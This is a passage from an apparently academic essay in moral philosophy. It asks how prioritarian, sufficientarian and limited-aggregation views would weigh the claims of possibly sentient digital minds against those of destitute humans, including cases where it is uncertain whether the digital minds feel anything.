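Kagan might seem able to avoid the objection by appealing to sufficiency. If humans and elves both have enough for beings of their status, and so do mice and sharks, none of the gaps is objectionable. Crummett replies that Kagan's argument would then depend on sufficientarianism, which is much more controversial than the claim that some distributive principle or other is true. He also doubts that we can know where the thresholds are.

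On Kagan's view, psychological capacities determine a being's threshold. But our judgements about a decent life follow what is normal for a species. Most of us think a human who dies at eighty has lived long enough. If we were elves and the poor among us died at eighty, we would think they had been cheated of a decent life. Zoo visitors would think the same of a Greenland shark that died after two years, but not of a mouse that did. The two beings in each pair have the same capacities and so should have the same threshold, so at least one of our judgements about each pair is wrong. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the true human threshold matched how long humans happen to live.

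A very low human threshold would also make it harder for Kagan to explain why a human at a negative level is a more serious matter than a mouse at the same level. His explanation is that the human is further below the human threshold than the mouse is below its own. If the human threshold were 5 and the mouse's were 0, that difference would be only five points, too small to explain much.

These doubts are worse for digital minds, because their owners decide what is normal for them. If companies usually ran digital minds for one week, a week might seem a full life, and a mind deleted after three days might seem to have missed only a little. If most digital minds were in mild distress, we might think one without distress had more than enough.

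### Fortune relative to capacity

A more general way to adjust is to say that beings with low well-being aren't always unfortunate. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, points out that being unable to walk on walls doesn't make him unfortunate, although flies can do it and he would be better off if he could. He would feel unfortunate if many other humans acquired the ability. We sometimes use narrower comparisons, as when people pitied Michael Jackson because they expected a star to live in perfect bliss. McMahan himself compares a being's well-being with what its native psychological capacities make possible, a standard Crisp mentions in discussing the contented dog.

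A rival account compares each being with the norm for its species. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that McMahan should be more open to such comparisons, since his account of an individual's potential is already partly comparative. The dispute matters most for people born with severe cognitive impairments, whose lives may be good relative to their own capacities but fall well below the human norm.

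Neither standard is easy to apply to software. A digital mind's "species" might be its model, its product line or everything its developer makes, and its capacities are unusually easy to change. Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* limits a being's capacity for welfare, or welfare range, to normal variation within its species. Otherwise, the possibility of engineering a pig that feels enormous pleasure would raise the capacity of every ordinary pig. The paper also quotes Vallentyne's distinction between capacity, which one can use now, and potential, which one would first have to develop. For example, most adults have the potential to play a simple piano piece, but few could do so without first learning how.

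If a digital mind could feel a greater range of pleasure only after an update that no one has installed, it presumably has the potential for that range but not the capacity. But an operator might be able to turn on the greater range by changing a single setting, and it is unclear whether the mind would then already have the capacity before the change. If it would, its fortune depends on a setting that no one has changed.

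Even with clear limits, a relative standard gives strange results for suffering. Suppose we measure a being's fortune by how far up its range it is, which is cruder than anything McMahan proposes. A human at 10 whose range runs from -100 to 100 is 55% of the way up. A digital mind at -50 whose range runs from -1,000 to 1,000 is 47.5% of the way up, so it seems only slightly less fortunate than the human. If its range runs from -50 to 50, the same suffering puts it at the bottom. A superhuman mind at 60 whose range runs from -100 to 1,000 is less than 15% of the way up, so it seems less fortunate than both the human and the digital mind with the wider range.

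It is hard to believe that agony matters less because the sufferer could have felt something worse, or that a mind with a good life should come before one in torment. Relative fortune is more plausible as a measure of whether a being lacks goods it could have had, so we could use it for that and judge suffering on a common scale. The human would then have a claim based on the ordinary human goods they lack, and the digital mind would have one based on its agony, but we still wouldn't know which claim is stronger.

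### When the adjustment favours the better off

Kagan lowers the threshold for mice so that resources don't go to them at people's expense. Applied consistently, the same rule would raise the threshold for any being with greater capacities than ours. For example, the threshold might be 5 for a simple digital mind, 25 for a human and 200 for a superhuman digital mind.

| | Level | Shortfall from own threshold | Shortfall from a shared threshold of 25 |
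|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digital mind | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Human without secure subsistence | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Superhuman digital mind | 60 | 140 | 0 |

The superhuman mind has no claim under a shared threshold but by far the largest claim under separate ones. A gain of 20 would reduce its shortfall by 20, compared with 15 for the human. If we square the shortfalls, its gain counts 23 times as much as the human's, and about three times as much as a 20-point relief for a simple mind in agony at -50. A rule meant to protect humans would therefore rank feeding them below comforting a being whose life is six times as good.

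These thresholds are invented, and Kagan doesn't discuss this case. But in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* he grants its starting point, that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds the idea humbling but acceptable. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, he also thinks that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would count morally because it has goals, even if it felt nothing. They reply that a thermostat also has a goal in this minimal sense.

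Letting thresholds rise with capacity only up to 25, the human level, would protect the human, but it faces an objection that Kagan raises to a similar proposal about status. Under that proposal, status would stop increasing within the range of normal human capacities, and he finds it hard to see what is so special about that range. The cap would also leave a simple mind in agony with a smaller shortfall than a human in the same agony, for no reason connected with how the agony feels.

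Another possibility is to measure each shortfall as a share of the being's own threshold. The human's shortfall is then 15/25, or 0.6, and help removes all of it. The superhuman mind's shortfall is 0.7, and a gain of 20 removes only 0.1, so the human comes first. But this brings back Kagan's original problem. Raising the contented program from 3 to 5 removes 0.4, so its gain of two points counts two-thirds as much as the human's gain of twenty.

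### Priority for groups

The philosopher Frank Hong applies priority to whole groups. He worries that super-beneficiaries could replace humanity. Most familiar theories of value imply that replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being, would make the world better. We could repeat the exchange until no humans were left. The ordinary priority view has the same implication, because it still counts the extra well-being as a gain.

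Hong's "group prioritarianism" applies the priority view's concave function *g* to each group's total well-being instead of to each individual's:

Overall value = *g*(total digital well-being) + *g*(total human well-being)

The more total well-being a group has, the less value a further point for any of its members adds. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and that *g* is the square root. If humans receive *x* percent of the resources and digital minds *y* percent, the best division maximizes √(1,000*y*) + √*x*. This gives digital minds 1,000 times the resources humans get, so humans get about 0.1%. If *g* is a logarithm, the factor of 1,000 only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best division, and each group gets half.

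The choice of function therefore matters a great deal. A share of 0.1% might be ample if we were dividing the resources of the universe, but it would be only $1 million from an aid budget of $1 billion.

Hong also considers needy digital minds. Suppose a large number of super-beneficiaries are slightly below the human average, at 49. With *b* at 0.02, the ordinary priority view weights a point for the destitute human at 10 about 2.2 times as heavily as a point for one of these minds. A thousandfold difference in efficiency far outweighs this, so digital needs would crowd out human ones. To prevent this, Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can sometimes take priority over a larger benefit to a worse-off one, if the better-off individual belongs to a much worse-off group.

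That is a serious drawback when the worse-off individual is suffering. In an example with two groups of ten, the human group has one person at 10 and nine at 60, for a total of 550. The table shows two possible digital groups and compares a gain for one digital mind with an equal gain for the destitute human. Hong's square root and logarithm don't work for negative totals, so the group figures use the exponential form. The value of *b* is 0.002 because the totals are roughly ten times as large as individual levels. Hong discusses thriving digital minds, so applying his view to a suffering group extends it, and these figures are not his.

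| Digital group | Who would gain | Ordinary priority view | Group prioritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 172 and one at -50 (total 1,498) | The mind at -50 | Digital gain counts 3.3 times as much | Human gain counts 6.7 times as much |
| Eight at -50 and two at 50 (total -300) | One of the minds at 50 | Human gain counts 2.2 times as much | Digital gain counts 5.5 times as much |

In the first case, the mind in agony loses its priority because other digital minds are happy, although their happiness does nothing for it. In the second, the digital group as a whole is suffering, so the protection for humans reverses, and even a flourishing digital mind comes before a human without secure food.

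The protection can also reverse when every digital mind is blissful. In Hong's example, an enormous population with lives barely worth living has a larger total than a few extremely happy royals, so his view favours the royals. The first digital minds might be in the royals' position. Suppose there are 8 billion humans at an average of 30 and a thousand digital minds at an average of 1,000. The human total is 240,000 times as large, so under the square root a point for a blissful digital mind counts about 490 times as much as a point for a starving human. Hong suggests that we could measure a group's well-being in a way that depends more on its average as the group grows. This would help here, but a suffering digital group would also have a low average, so the problem in the second row of the table would remain.

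Hong's view also depends on how we draw the groups. If each individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. He proposes that the relevant groups are those that help explain very large differences in well-being, and he lets our judgements about fair distribution help decide which groups count. This rules out arbitrary groups, such as people whose surnames begin with K. But if we choose the groups partly because they protect humans, the theory can't give us an independent reason to protect humans.

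Hong's own test may not favour a simple division between humans and digital minds. Poverty explains large differences among humans, and whatever makes some digital minds suffer explains large differences among digital minds. Destitute humans could therefore form one group and suffering digital minds another. If the groups consisted of one human at 10 and eight digital minds at -50, group prioritarianism would put the digital minds first, as the ordinary priority view does.

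## Many minds and uncertain suffering

Hong designed group prioritarianism to stop an enormous digital population from crowding out humans. The ordinary priority view has no such limit, because it adds up the weighted gains of everyone who would benefit, however small each gain is. This problem doesn't show up in the standard case, which has one being on each side and treats the digital mind's suffering as certain. This section relaxes both assumptions. Its figures for digital minds are illustrative and do not come from the literature.

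### When small gains add up

Suppose the money could either raise the human from 10 to 30 or raise each of a group of fairly comfortable digital minds from 28 to 29. With *b* at 0.02, the human's gain counts for 13.5 and each digital mind's gain counts for 0.57, so 24 digital minds are enough to outweigh the human, although each is already better off than the human. A utilitarian would require 21, so giving priority to the worse off raises the number needed by only three.

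The priority view protects the human better against minds that are thriving. If each mind gained one point, it would take 101 minds at 100 to outweigh the human, or about 300,000 minds at 500. A crowd of ordinary minds is therefore a much bigger problem for this view than a few ecstatic ones. Even gains of a hundredth of a point would outweigh the human if about 2,400 minds each rose from 28 to 28.01.

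Low running costs make large groups cheap to help. In the energy example from Shulman and Bostrom, sustaining a digital mind costs 1/120 as much as sustaining a human. Suppose that improving a digital mind's year by one point also costs 1/120 as much as helping the human. The same money then helps 120 minds, whose gains together count five times as much as the human's. If costs fell by another factor of ten, the digital gains would count fifty times as much. The human would lose out every year because digital minds are so cheap to help, not because any of them was in need.

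### Claims too small to count

Philosophers usually discuss whether many slight benefits can outweigh one large one by imagining a choice between saving one life and curing an enormous number of mild headaches. Alastair Norcross, who introduced the case, concludes that curing enough headaches would outweigh saving the life. Most people find that hard to accept, but few want to ignore numbers altogether, since it also seems wrong to save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis.

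Limited aggregation is meant to accommodate both reactions. On this view, a claim counts against a larger one only if it is large enough by comparison. T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm defended early versions. Scanlon held that permanent paralysis is serious enough to count against a death but a headache is not. Kamm's explanation is that even considering someone else's very minor loss would be disrespectful to a dying person.

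In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned the idea into a rule called "Aggregate Relevant Claims". A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain and the worse off its holder would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then choose the option that satisfies the relevant claims with the greatest total strength.

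Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with Which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for when a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one. We imagine being the person with the weaker claim, with as much concern for ourselves as morality allows, and ask whether we could put our own claim before the stranger's. Someone who is about to become paraplegic may use their only medicine on themselves even if a stranger will die without it, but someone with a headache may not. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

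Voorhoeve also reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% gave this pattern of answers, and 31% thought that neither condition could ever outweigh a death. Only 4% thought that both could, as utilitarianism and the standard priority view require. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the question, but the result suggests that unlimited adding is unpopular even among people who have studied it.

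A digital mind at 28 that wants one more point seems to fail the test. If it had a year's supply of food for a hungry stranger, it could hardly trade it for a slightly more pleasant year of its own. Its claim is then irrelevant to the human's, whether there are 24 such minds or 24 billion. (People do buy small comforts with money that could have fed someone, and most of us don't condemn them. The test gives a clear answer only if we imagine the two parties alone together, with nobody else able to help.)

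Claims are stronger when the claimant is worse off, which favours digital minds in agony. Suppose we measure strength with the exponential formula, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Voorhoeve proposes neither the formula nor the fraction. In the standard case, the human's claim is about 30% as strong as the digital mind's, so it is relevant, and four hungry humans would outweigh the digital mind. But suppose the digital mind is at -300 and the money would raise it by one point. With *b* at 0.02, that point counts for 399, and the human's claim is only a thirtieth as strong. No number of hungry humans could then outweigh one barely noticeable improvement, whereas 30 would on the ordinary priority view.

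Limited aggregation can thus be harder on humans than the priority view is. The sympathy test handles this case better than a fixed fraction. A person is surely permitted to keep a year's food, even if giving it up would make a stranger's agony very slightly milder. The human's claim therefore stays relevant, and the combined claims of enough hungry humans can prevail.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues that every version of limited aggregation has one of two unacceptable results. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) illustrates them with hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. A lost finger is too small to count against a death, so we help Ward A. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B.

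On some versions of the view, we now compare the five lost limbs with the death. A lost limb is serious enough to count against a death, and Hart assumes that five outweigh it. Once the death is outweighed, the thousand fingers count against the cases of paraplegia and outweigh those too. We would therefore switch to Ward B, although Ward A received more new patients with worse conditions.

The other result appears when we start with separate choices. Five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. Suppose the hospital then merges the limb and finger wards into one, and the death and paraplegia wards into another. Any version that avoids the first result must help the merged death and paraplegia ward. It seems strange that merging the wards should reverse the priority when the limb and finger wards each came first in the separate choices.

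Hart agrees that the first result is devastating but shows that a version of the view can avoid it. The second is unavoidable, but Hart argues that we can accept it. Things often change in value when we combine them. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. Merging the wards similarly changes which claims compete, because claims against losing fingers now compete with a claim against dying.

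Hart's solution is to match each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the merged wards, we match the lost limbs with the cases of paraplegia. Nothing that remains could outweigh the death, so we disregard the fingers and save the dying patient's ward. This choice is also easier to explain to the people we don't save, because we can tell them that we are busy saving others from paraplegia rather than saving fingers.

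Horton uses an example to argue that the second result is still absurd. Each of the two separate choices has its own pair of buttons, and we can press one button in each pair. If our arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, we should save the two winning groups. If our arms were slightly longer, we could press two buttons together and save the two losing groups instead. Hart replies that the length of our arms is irrelevant. On Hart's view, we should treat the choices separately unless what we do in one restricts what we can do in the other, and here it doesn't.

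This is a good answer about the buttons, but it is less helpful for an aid budget, where each payment leaves less money for the others. Money that makes digital minds slightly more comfortable could nearly always have fed someone. If all spending is treated as one decision, small digital claims count for nothing until no one is hungry. If an agency has a separate fund for digital minds, the same claims can count within that fund, so the agency could change which claims matter by moving money between accounts.

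Horton also objects that limited aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts when there is risk and we make several decisions in a row. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same problem arises without risk. Wu traces it to a conflict with certain principles about choice over time, and argues that we should reject those principles. Patrick Tomlin separately argues that the view violates plausible consistency requirements, and Mann tries to answer this objection in *The relevance view*. These disputes show that limited aggregation has real drawbacks, but many people will think the alternative, letting 24 comfortable minds outweigh a destitute human, is worse.

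### Lohmar's argument about very different minds

The rule that benefits never count against vastly larger ones looks less attractive when the smaller benefits go to humans. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar, 2025) discusses animals whose welfare range is tiny beside ours, for example less than a thousandth as wide. Someone might use the rule to argue that nothing we do for such animals could outweigh a human life. But it would also imply that nothing done for humans could outweigh the life of a being whose welfare range made ours look just as tiny.

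Lohmar imagines that we could either benefit one such being about a million times as much as any human can benefit, or use the same resources to give a billion humans the largest benefit they can receive. Helping the humans would do about a thousand times as much good in total. The rule still favors the single being, because each human's benefit is tiny compared with its own. This seems clearly wrong, even to someone who would give resources to Nozick's utility monster, since the monster at least gains more than everyone else combined.

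The argument is more convincing than most appeals to intuition about humans because, as Lohmar points out, we have almost no self-interest in the judgement. We know of no beings with such wide ranges, though Lohmar mentions in a footnote that sentient AI systems might one day have them. Saving the rule with a fixed threshold, above which every benefit counts and which a human life exceeds, would be hard to defend. A being with a vast range would presumably set the threshold much higher, and we have no good reason to think our choice is the correct one.

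Lohmar adds two arguments in favour of beings with narrow ranges. The first appeals to fairness. If a human life always comes first, we should never help these beings, however cheaply we could do it, because we could nearly always spend the money on saving a human life instead. Lohmar compares this to putting one healthy person's life before any number of disabled people's lives. The second appeals to empathy. A small animal's life may contain little by our standards, but it is all the animal has. Neither argument shows that headaches can outweigh a life, because a headache is a small matter for the person who has it.

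Lohmar proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough compared with the competing benefit, either in absolute size or as a share of its recipient's range. Many bees' lives can then count against a human life because each is a large share of a bee's range, and human headaches count against a bee's life because of their absolute size. If only shares mattered, no number of human headaches could outweigh the life of one bee, since a headache takes up so little of a human's range.

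To apply this to digital minds, we again set the limit at a fifth, which is not Lohmar's figure. Lohmar measures ranges over a lifetime, but we use a single year to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a human's year can run from -100 to 100. A gain of 20 is then 10% of the 200-point range. The table shows whether the smaller claim counts against the larger one.

| Smaller claim | Larger claim | Absolute size, smaller to larger | Share of range, smaller to larger | Does the smaller claim count? |
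|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind gains 2, range 200 | Human gains 20 | 1/10 | 1% to 10% | No |
| Digital mind gains 2, range 5 | Human gains 20 | 1/10 | 40% to 10% | Yes |
| Human gains 20 | Digital mind gains 1,000, range 10,000 | 1/50 | 10% to 10% | Yes |
| Human gains 20 | Digital mind gains 1,000, range 1,200 | 1/50 | 10% to 83% | No |

The first two rows involve mild distress. If a digital mind with a range like ours is at -2, relieving it is too small a benefit to compete with a human's subsistence, however many such minds there are. If a much simpler mind is in the same distress, relieving it does compete. With *b* at 0.02, relieving it counts for 2.04, so seven such minds outweigh the human. A developer could make the distress count just by building minds that can't feel anything worse.

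Lohmar accepts something similar for people, and thinks that headaches could count against a life if the patients had an extremely limited capacity for well-being. That is plausible if a headache could spoil a patient's whole life. It is harder to accept that when two minds feel the same mild distress, one counts and the other doesn't. The fairness and empathy arguments support giving simple minds some consideration, but they don't show that seven of them should come before a person without secure food.

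In the last two rows, a digital mind in extreme agony rises from -1,000 to 0. If its range is very wide, the human's claim counts. Without priority weights, 51 hungry humans would outweigh the digital mind. With *b* at 0.01 it would take about 134,000, and with *b* at 0.02 about 1.8 billion, which is more than twice the number of people in extreme poverty. So even when human claims count under Lohmar's principle, steep priority weights can still leave them outweighed.

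If the digital mind's range is only 1,200, the relief takes up so much of it that the human's claim no longer counts. A larger human benefit would still count, such as raising a famine victim from -70 to 10, which takes up 40% of a human's range, almost half the digital mind's share. Lohmar's principle guarantees that the greatest human benefits, such as saving a life, will count, but it does not guarantee this for a year of better subsistence.

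### Two ways to weigh a chance of suffering

We return to the case of one digital mind, but we now suppose that we don't know whether it feels anything. There is some chance that it is at -50 and that help would raise it to -30. Otherwise it feels nothing and help achieves nothing. For now, we assume that a thing without feelings is at 0.

A utilitarian multiplies the gain of 20 by its probability, so a 10% chance makes the relief worth 2. A prioritarian has to decide whether to apply the priority function *g* before or after averaging:

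Ex post value = the average of *g*(well-being) over the possible outcomes

Ex ante value = *g*(average well-being over the possible outcomes)

*Ex post* means judging how things would turn out, while *ex ante* means judging each being's prospects beforehand. In either case, we then add up the values for everyone.

On the ex post method, relief from agony counts for 44.8 if the agony is certain, and for 4.5 if its probability is 10%. On the ex ante method, we first average the digital mind's possible levels of well-being, which gives -5 without help and -3 with it. This rise counts for only 2.2, because a mind at -5 hardly seems badly off. Both figures are far below the human's 13.5.

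| Chance that the mind suffers | Utilitarian value of relief | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 6 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 10 | 22.4 | 14.9 |
| 100% | 20 | 44.8 | 44.8 |

For a prioritarian, the digital mind and the human have equal priority when the probability that the mind feels anything is about 30% ex post or just over 46% ex ante. A utilitarian, who counts the human's gain as 20, would need to be certain that it does. A prioritarian can therefore put the digital mind first while thinking it probably feels nothing. But Chalmers's estimate of 5–10% for the language models of 2023 is well below both thresholds, even though it was only for consciousness.

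The choice of method matters more as the possible suffering gets worse. The next table gives the probability at which a gain of 20 for the digital mind matches the human's gain, with *b* set to 0.02.

| Level if the mind suffers | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| -50 | 30% | 46% |
| -200 | 1.5% | 26% |
| -500 | 0.004% | 15% |

At a welfare level of -500, an ex post prioritarian would help the digital mind before the human even if the chance that it was suffering were only about one in 27,000. This is hard to believe, though it is partly further evidence that a *b* of 0.02 is too steep for such extreme levels.

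### The case for each method

The main argument for the ex ante method is that it never makes us act against the only being our choice affects, so it avoids the objection about the patient with two possible conditions. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Equality versus Priority* gives a similar example about Cathy, a healthy teenager with a 50% chance of becoming disabled. If her parents move to the city, her wellbeing will be 39 with the disability and 60 without it. If they move to a suburb, it will be 30 or 70. The ex ante method chooses the suburb, where her average is 50 rather than 49.5, while the ex post method chooses the city if its priority function is steep enough.

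A case with two children supports the ex post method. Suppose that either Frank or Gwyneth will become disabled, with equal chances, and that the levels are the same as in Cathy's case. Each child's average is again higher in the suburb, so the ex ante method selects the suburb. But one child is certain to become disabled, and that child would be at 30 in the suburb and 39 in the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think we should choose the city for that child's sake, whoever it turns out to be. They also think the ex post method is wrong about Cathy, and conclude that egalitarianism handles the cases better than either method.

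Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2023), in *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, derive the ex post method from a set of conditions. One of them implies that an option is better if it would be better however the uncertain facts turned out. The ex ante method violates this in the case of Frank and Gwyneth. It would favor the city if we knew that Frank would be disabled, or if we knew that Gwyneth would be, but it favors the suburb because we don't know which. The drawback of the ex post method, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can favor an option that lowers everyone's expected well-being.

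A similar case could easily arise with digital minds. Suppose we know that exactly one of a hundred programs is in agony at -50. We can't tell which, but the money would relieve it. The ex post method counts this relief as 44.8, the same as if we knew which program was suffering. The ex ante method gives each program an average of -0.5, and all hundred improvements together count only 20.2. If the same money could instead raise the human from 10 to 50, which counts 22.5, we would help the human under the ex ante method. Not knowing which program is suffering would remove nearly all of its priority. This seems a powerful reason to prefer the ex post method here.

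Parfit proposed a hybrid that gives weight to both prospects and outcomes, but he did not say how much weight each should have. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find it more plausible than either method alone, though they think following it can still mean acting against the interests of someone like Cathy. For a digital mind with a 10% chance of suffering, the relief would have a value of 3.3 under a simple average of the two methods, and no other weighting could bring it close to the human's 13.5.

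### Whether an unfeeling thing is at zero

Cathy's case differs from the digital mind's because both of her possible futures are hers, so it makes sense for her parents to balance one against the other on her behalf. If a program feels nothing, there may be nobody whose interests we could balance against the agony.

Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that consciousness is what makes something capable of being better or worse off. On this view, an unconscious program has no well-being level at all, so assigning it zero is as much a mistake as assigning it 10 or -50. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* similarly observes that calling a flower's life good for the flower sounds like a category mistake. Philosophers have a similar dispute about people who don't exist. Neil Feit holds that they have a well-being level of zero. Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being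 without Being?*, respond to this view, which faces what they call the "problem of the subject", the problem of how anyone could have a well-being level in a situation where they don't exist.

The ex post method barely depends on the level we assign to an unfeeling program. Help makes no difference to such a program, so its level is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The ex ante method does depend on it, because the level is part of an average. If we set the level at 10 rather than 0, a 10% chance of relief counts for 1.8 instead of 2.2. If an unfeeling program has no level, we can't calculate the average.

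We could instead average only over the possibilities in which the program is conscious, and then multiply the result by the chance that it is. If consciousness would certainly bring agony, this gives 10% of 44.8, which is the same 4.5 as the ex post method. But a conscious mind could also feel nothing good or bad, and zero seems the right level for such a mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance of agony, a 10% chance of neutral consciousness and an 80% chance of no consciousness. If the program is conscious, its average rises from -25 to -15. That rise counts for 14.9, and multiplying it by the 20% chance of consciousness gives 3.0. The figure of 46% therefore depends on treating an unconscious program's life as exactly as good as a neutral conscious one's. If an unconscious program has no life to go well or badly, the true figure is lower.

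### A chance of falling short

Sufficientarians also have to choose between judging outcomes and judging prospects. If the threshold is 25 and we use the ex post method, helping a digital mind with a 10% chance of suffering reduces its expected shortfall by 2, while helping the human reduces theirs by 15. The digital mind comes first only if it is more than 75% likely to suffer. If we square the shortfalls, that figure drops to about 9%, or about 18% if we first average the digital mind's well-being. Squaring thus makes a sufficientarian much more willing than the prioritarian in our example to act on a small chance of suffering.

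Absolute priority for beings below the threshold gives small chances of suffering far more weight. If the threshold is at neutral, the digital mind has the only urgent claim, even if its chance of suffering is one in a million. If the threshold is lower, say at -10, the ex ante and ex post methods give different results. A digital mind with a 10% chance of being at -50 averages -5, so it has enough on the ex ante method. It still has a claim on the ex post method, because Adler and colleagues treat any chance of falling below the threshold as a serious problem.

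They also prove that absolute priority can't fit into an ordinary expected value calculation, where we give each outcome one score and compare the averages. Every level below the line would need a separate range of scores to leave room for gains above the line, and there aren't enough numbers for them all. An ex post sufficientarian therefore has to calculate expected value below the line first and use well-being above it only to break ties.

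If an unfeeling thing has a level of 0 and the threshold is 25, every unconscious program and every rock has a shortfall of 25. These shortfalls don't affect a choice that leaves them unchanged, but they would ruin any count of how many beings lack enough. This is another reason to say that unfeeling things have no level.

### Many minds that may feel nothing

Some cases involve both many minds and uncertainty about whether they suffer. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one program, each a separate being if it is a being at all, and there is a 1% chance that they are in agony. Since the copies are identical, presumably either all of them suffer or none does. If the money would relieve them all, the relief is worth 448 by the ex post method and about 202 by the ex ante method, both many times the human's 13.5. A utilitarian would value the relief at 200, ten times the human's gain.

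Limited aggregation could block this, depending on whether we apply it before or after discounting the copies' claims for uncertainty. If we discount first, each copy's claim falls to 1% of its strength, or 0.45, which is too little to count against the human's, so the copies lose however many there are. If we apply limited aggregation first, supposing that the copies do suffer, each has a stronger claim than the human. We then apply the 1% only when we add the claims up, and the copies win easily.

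Both orders have problems. Reducing the claims first means ignoring a 1% chance that a billion beings are in agony because the chance is small for each of them. But we would take seriously a 1% chance that a dam will burst and drown a whole town, even though each resident has only a 1% chance of drowning. Adding first seems right for a disaster like this, but it lets very speculative claims outweigh the human's. On the ex post method, a billion copies of a program with a one-in-a-million chance of being in agony would count for about 44,800, more than 3,000 times as much as a person without secure food.
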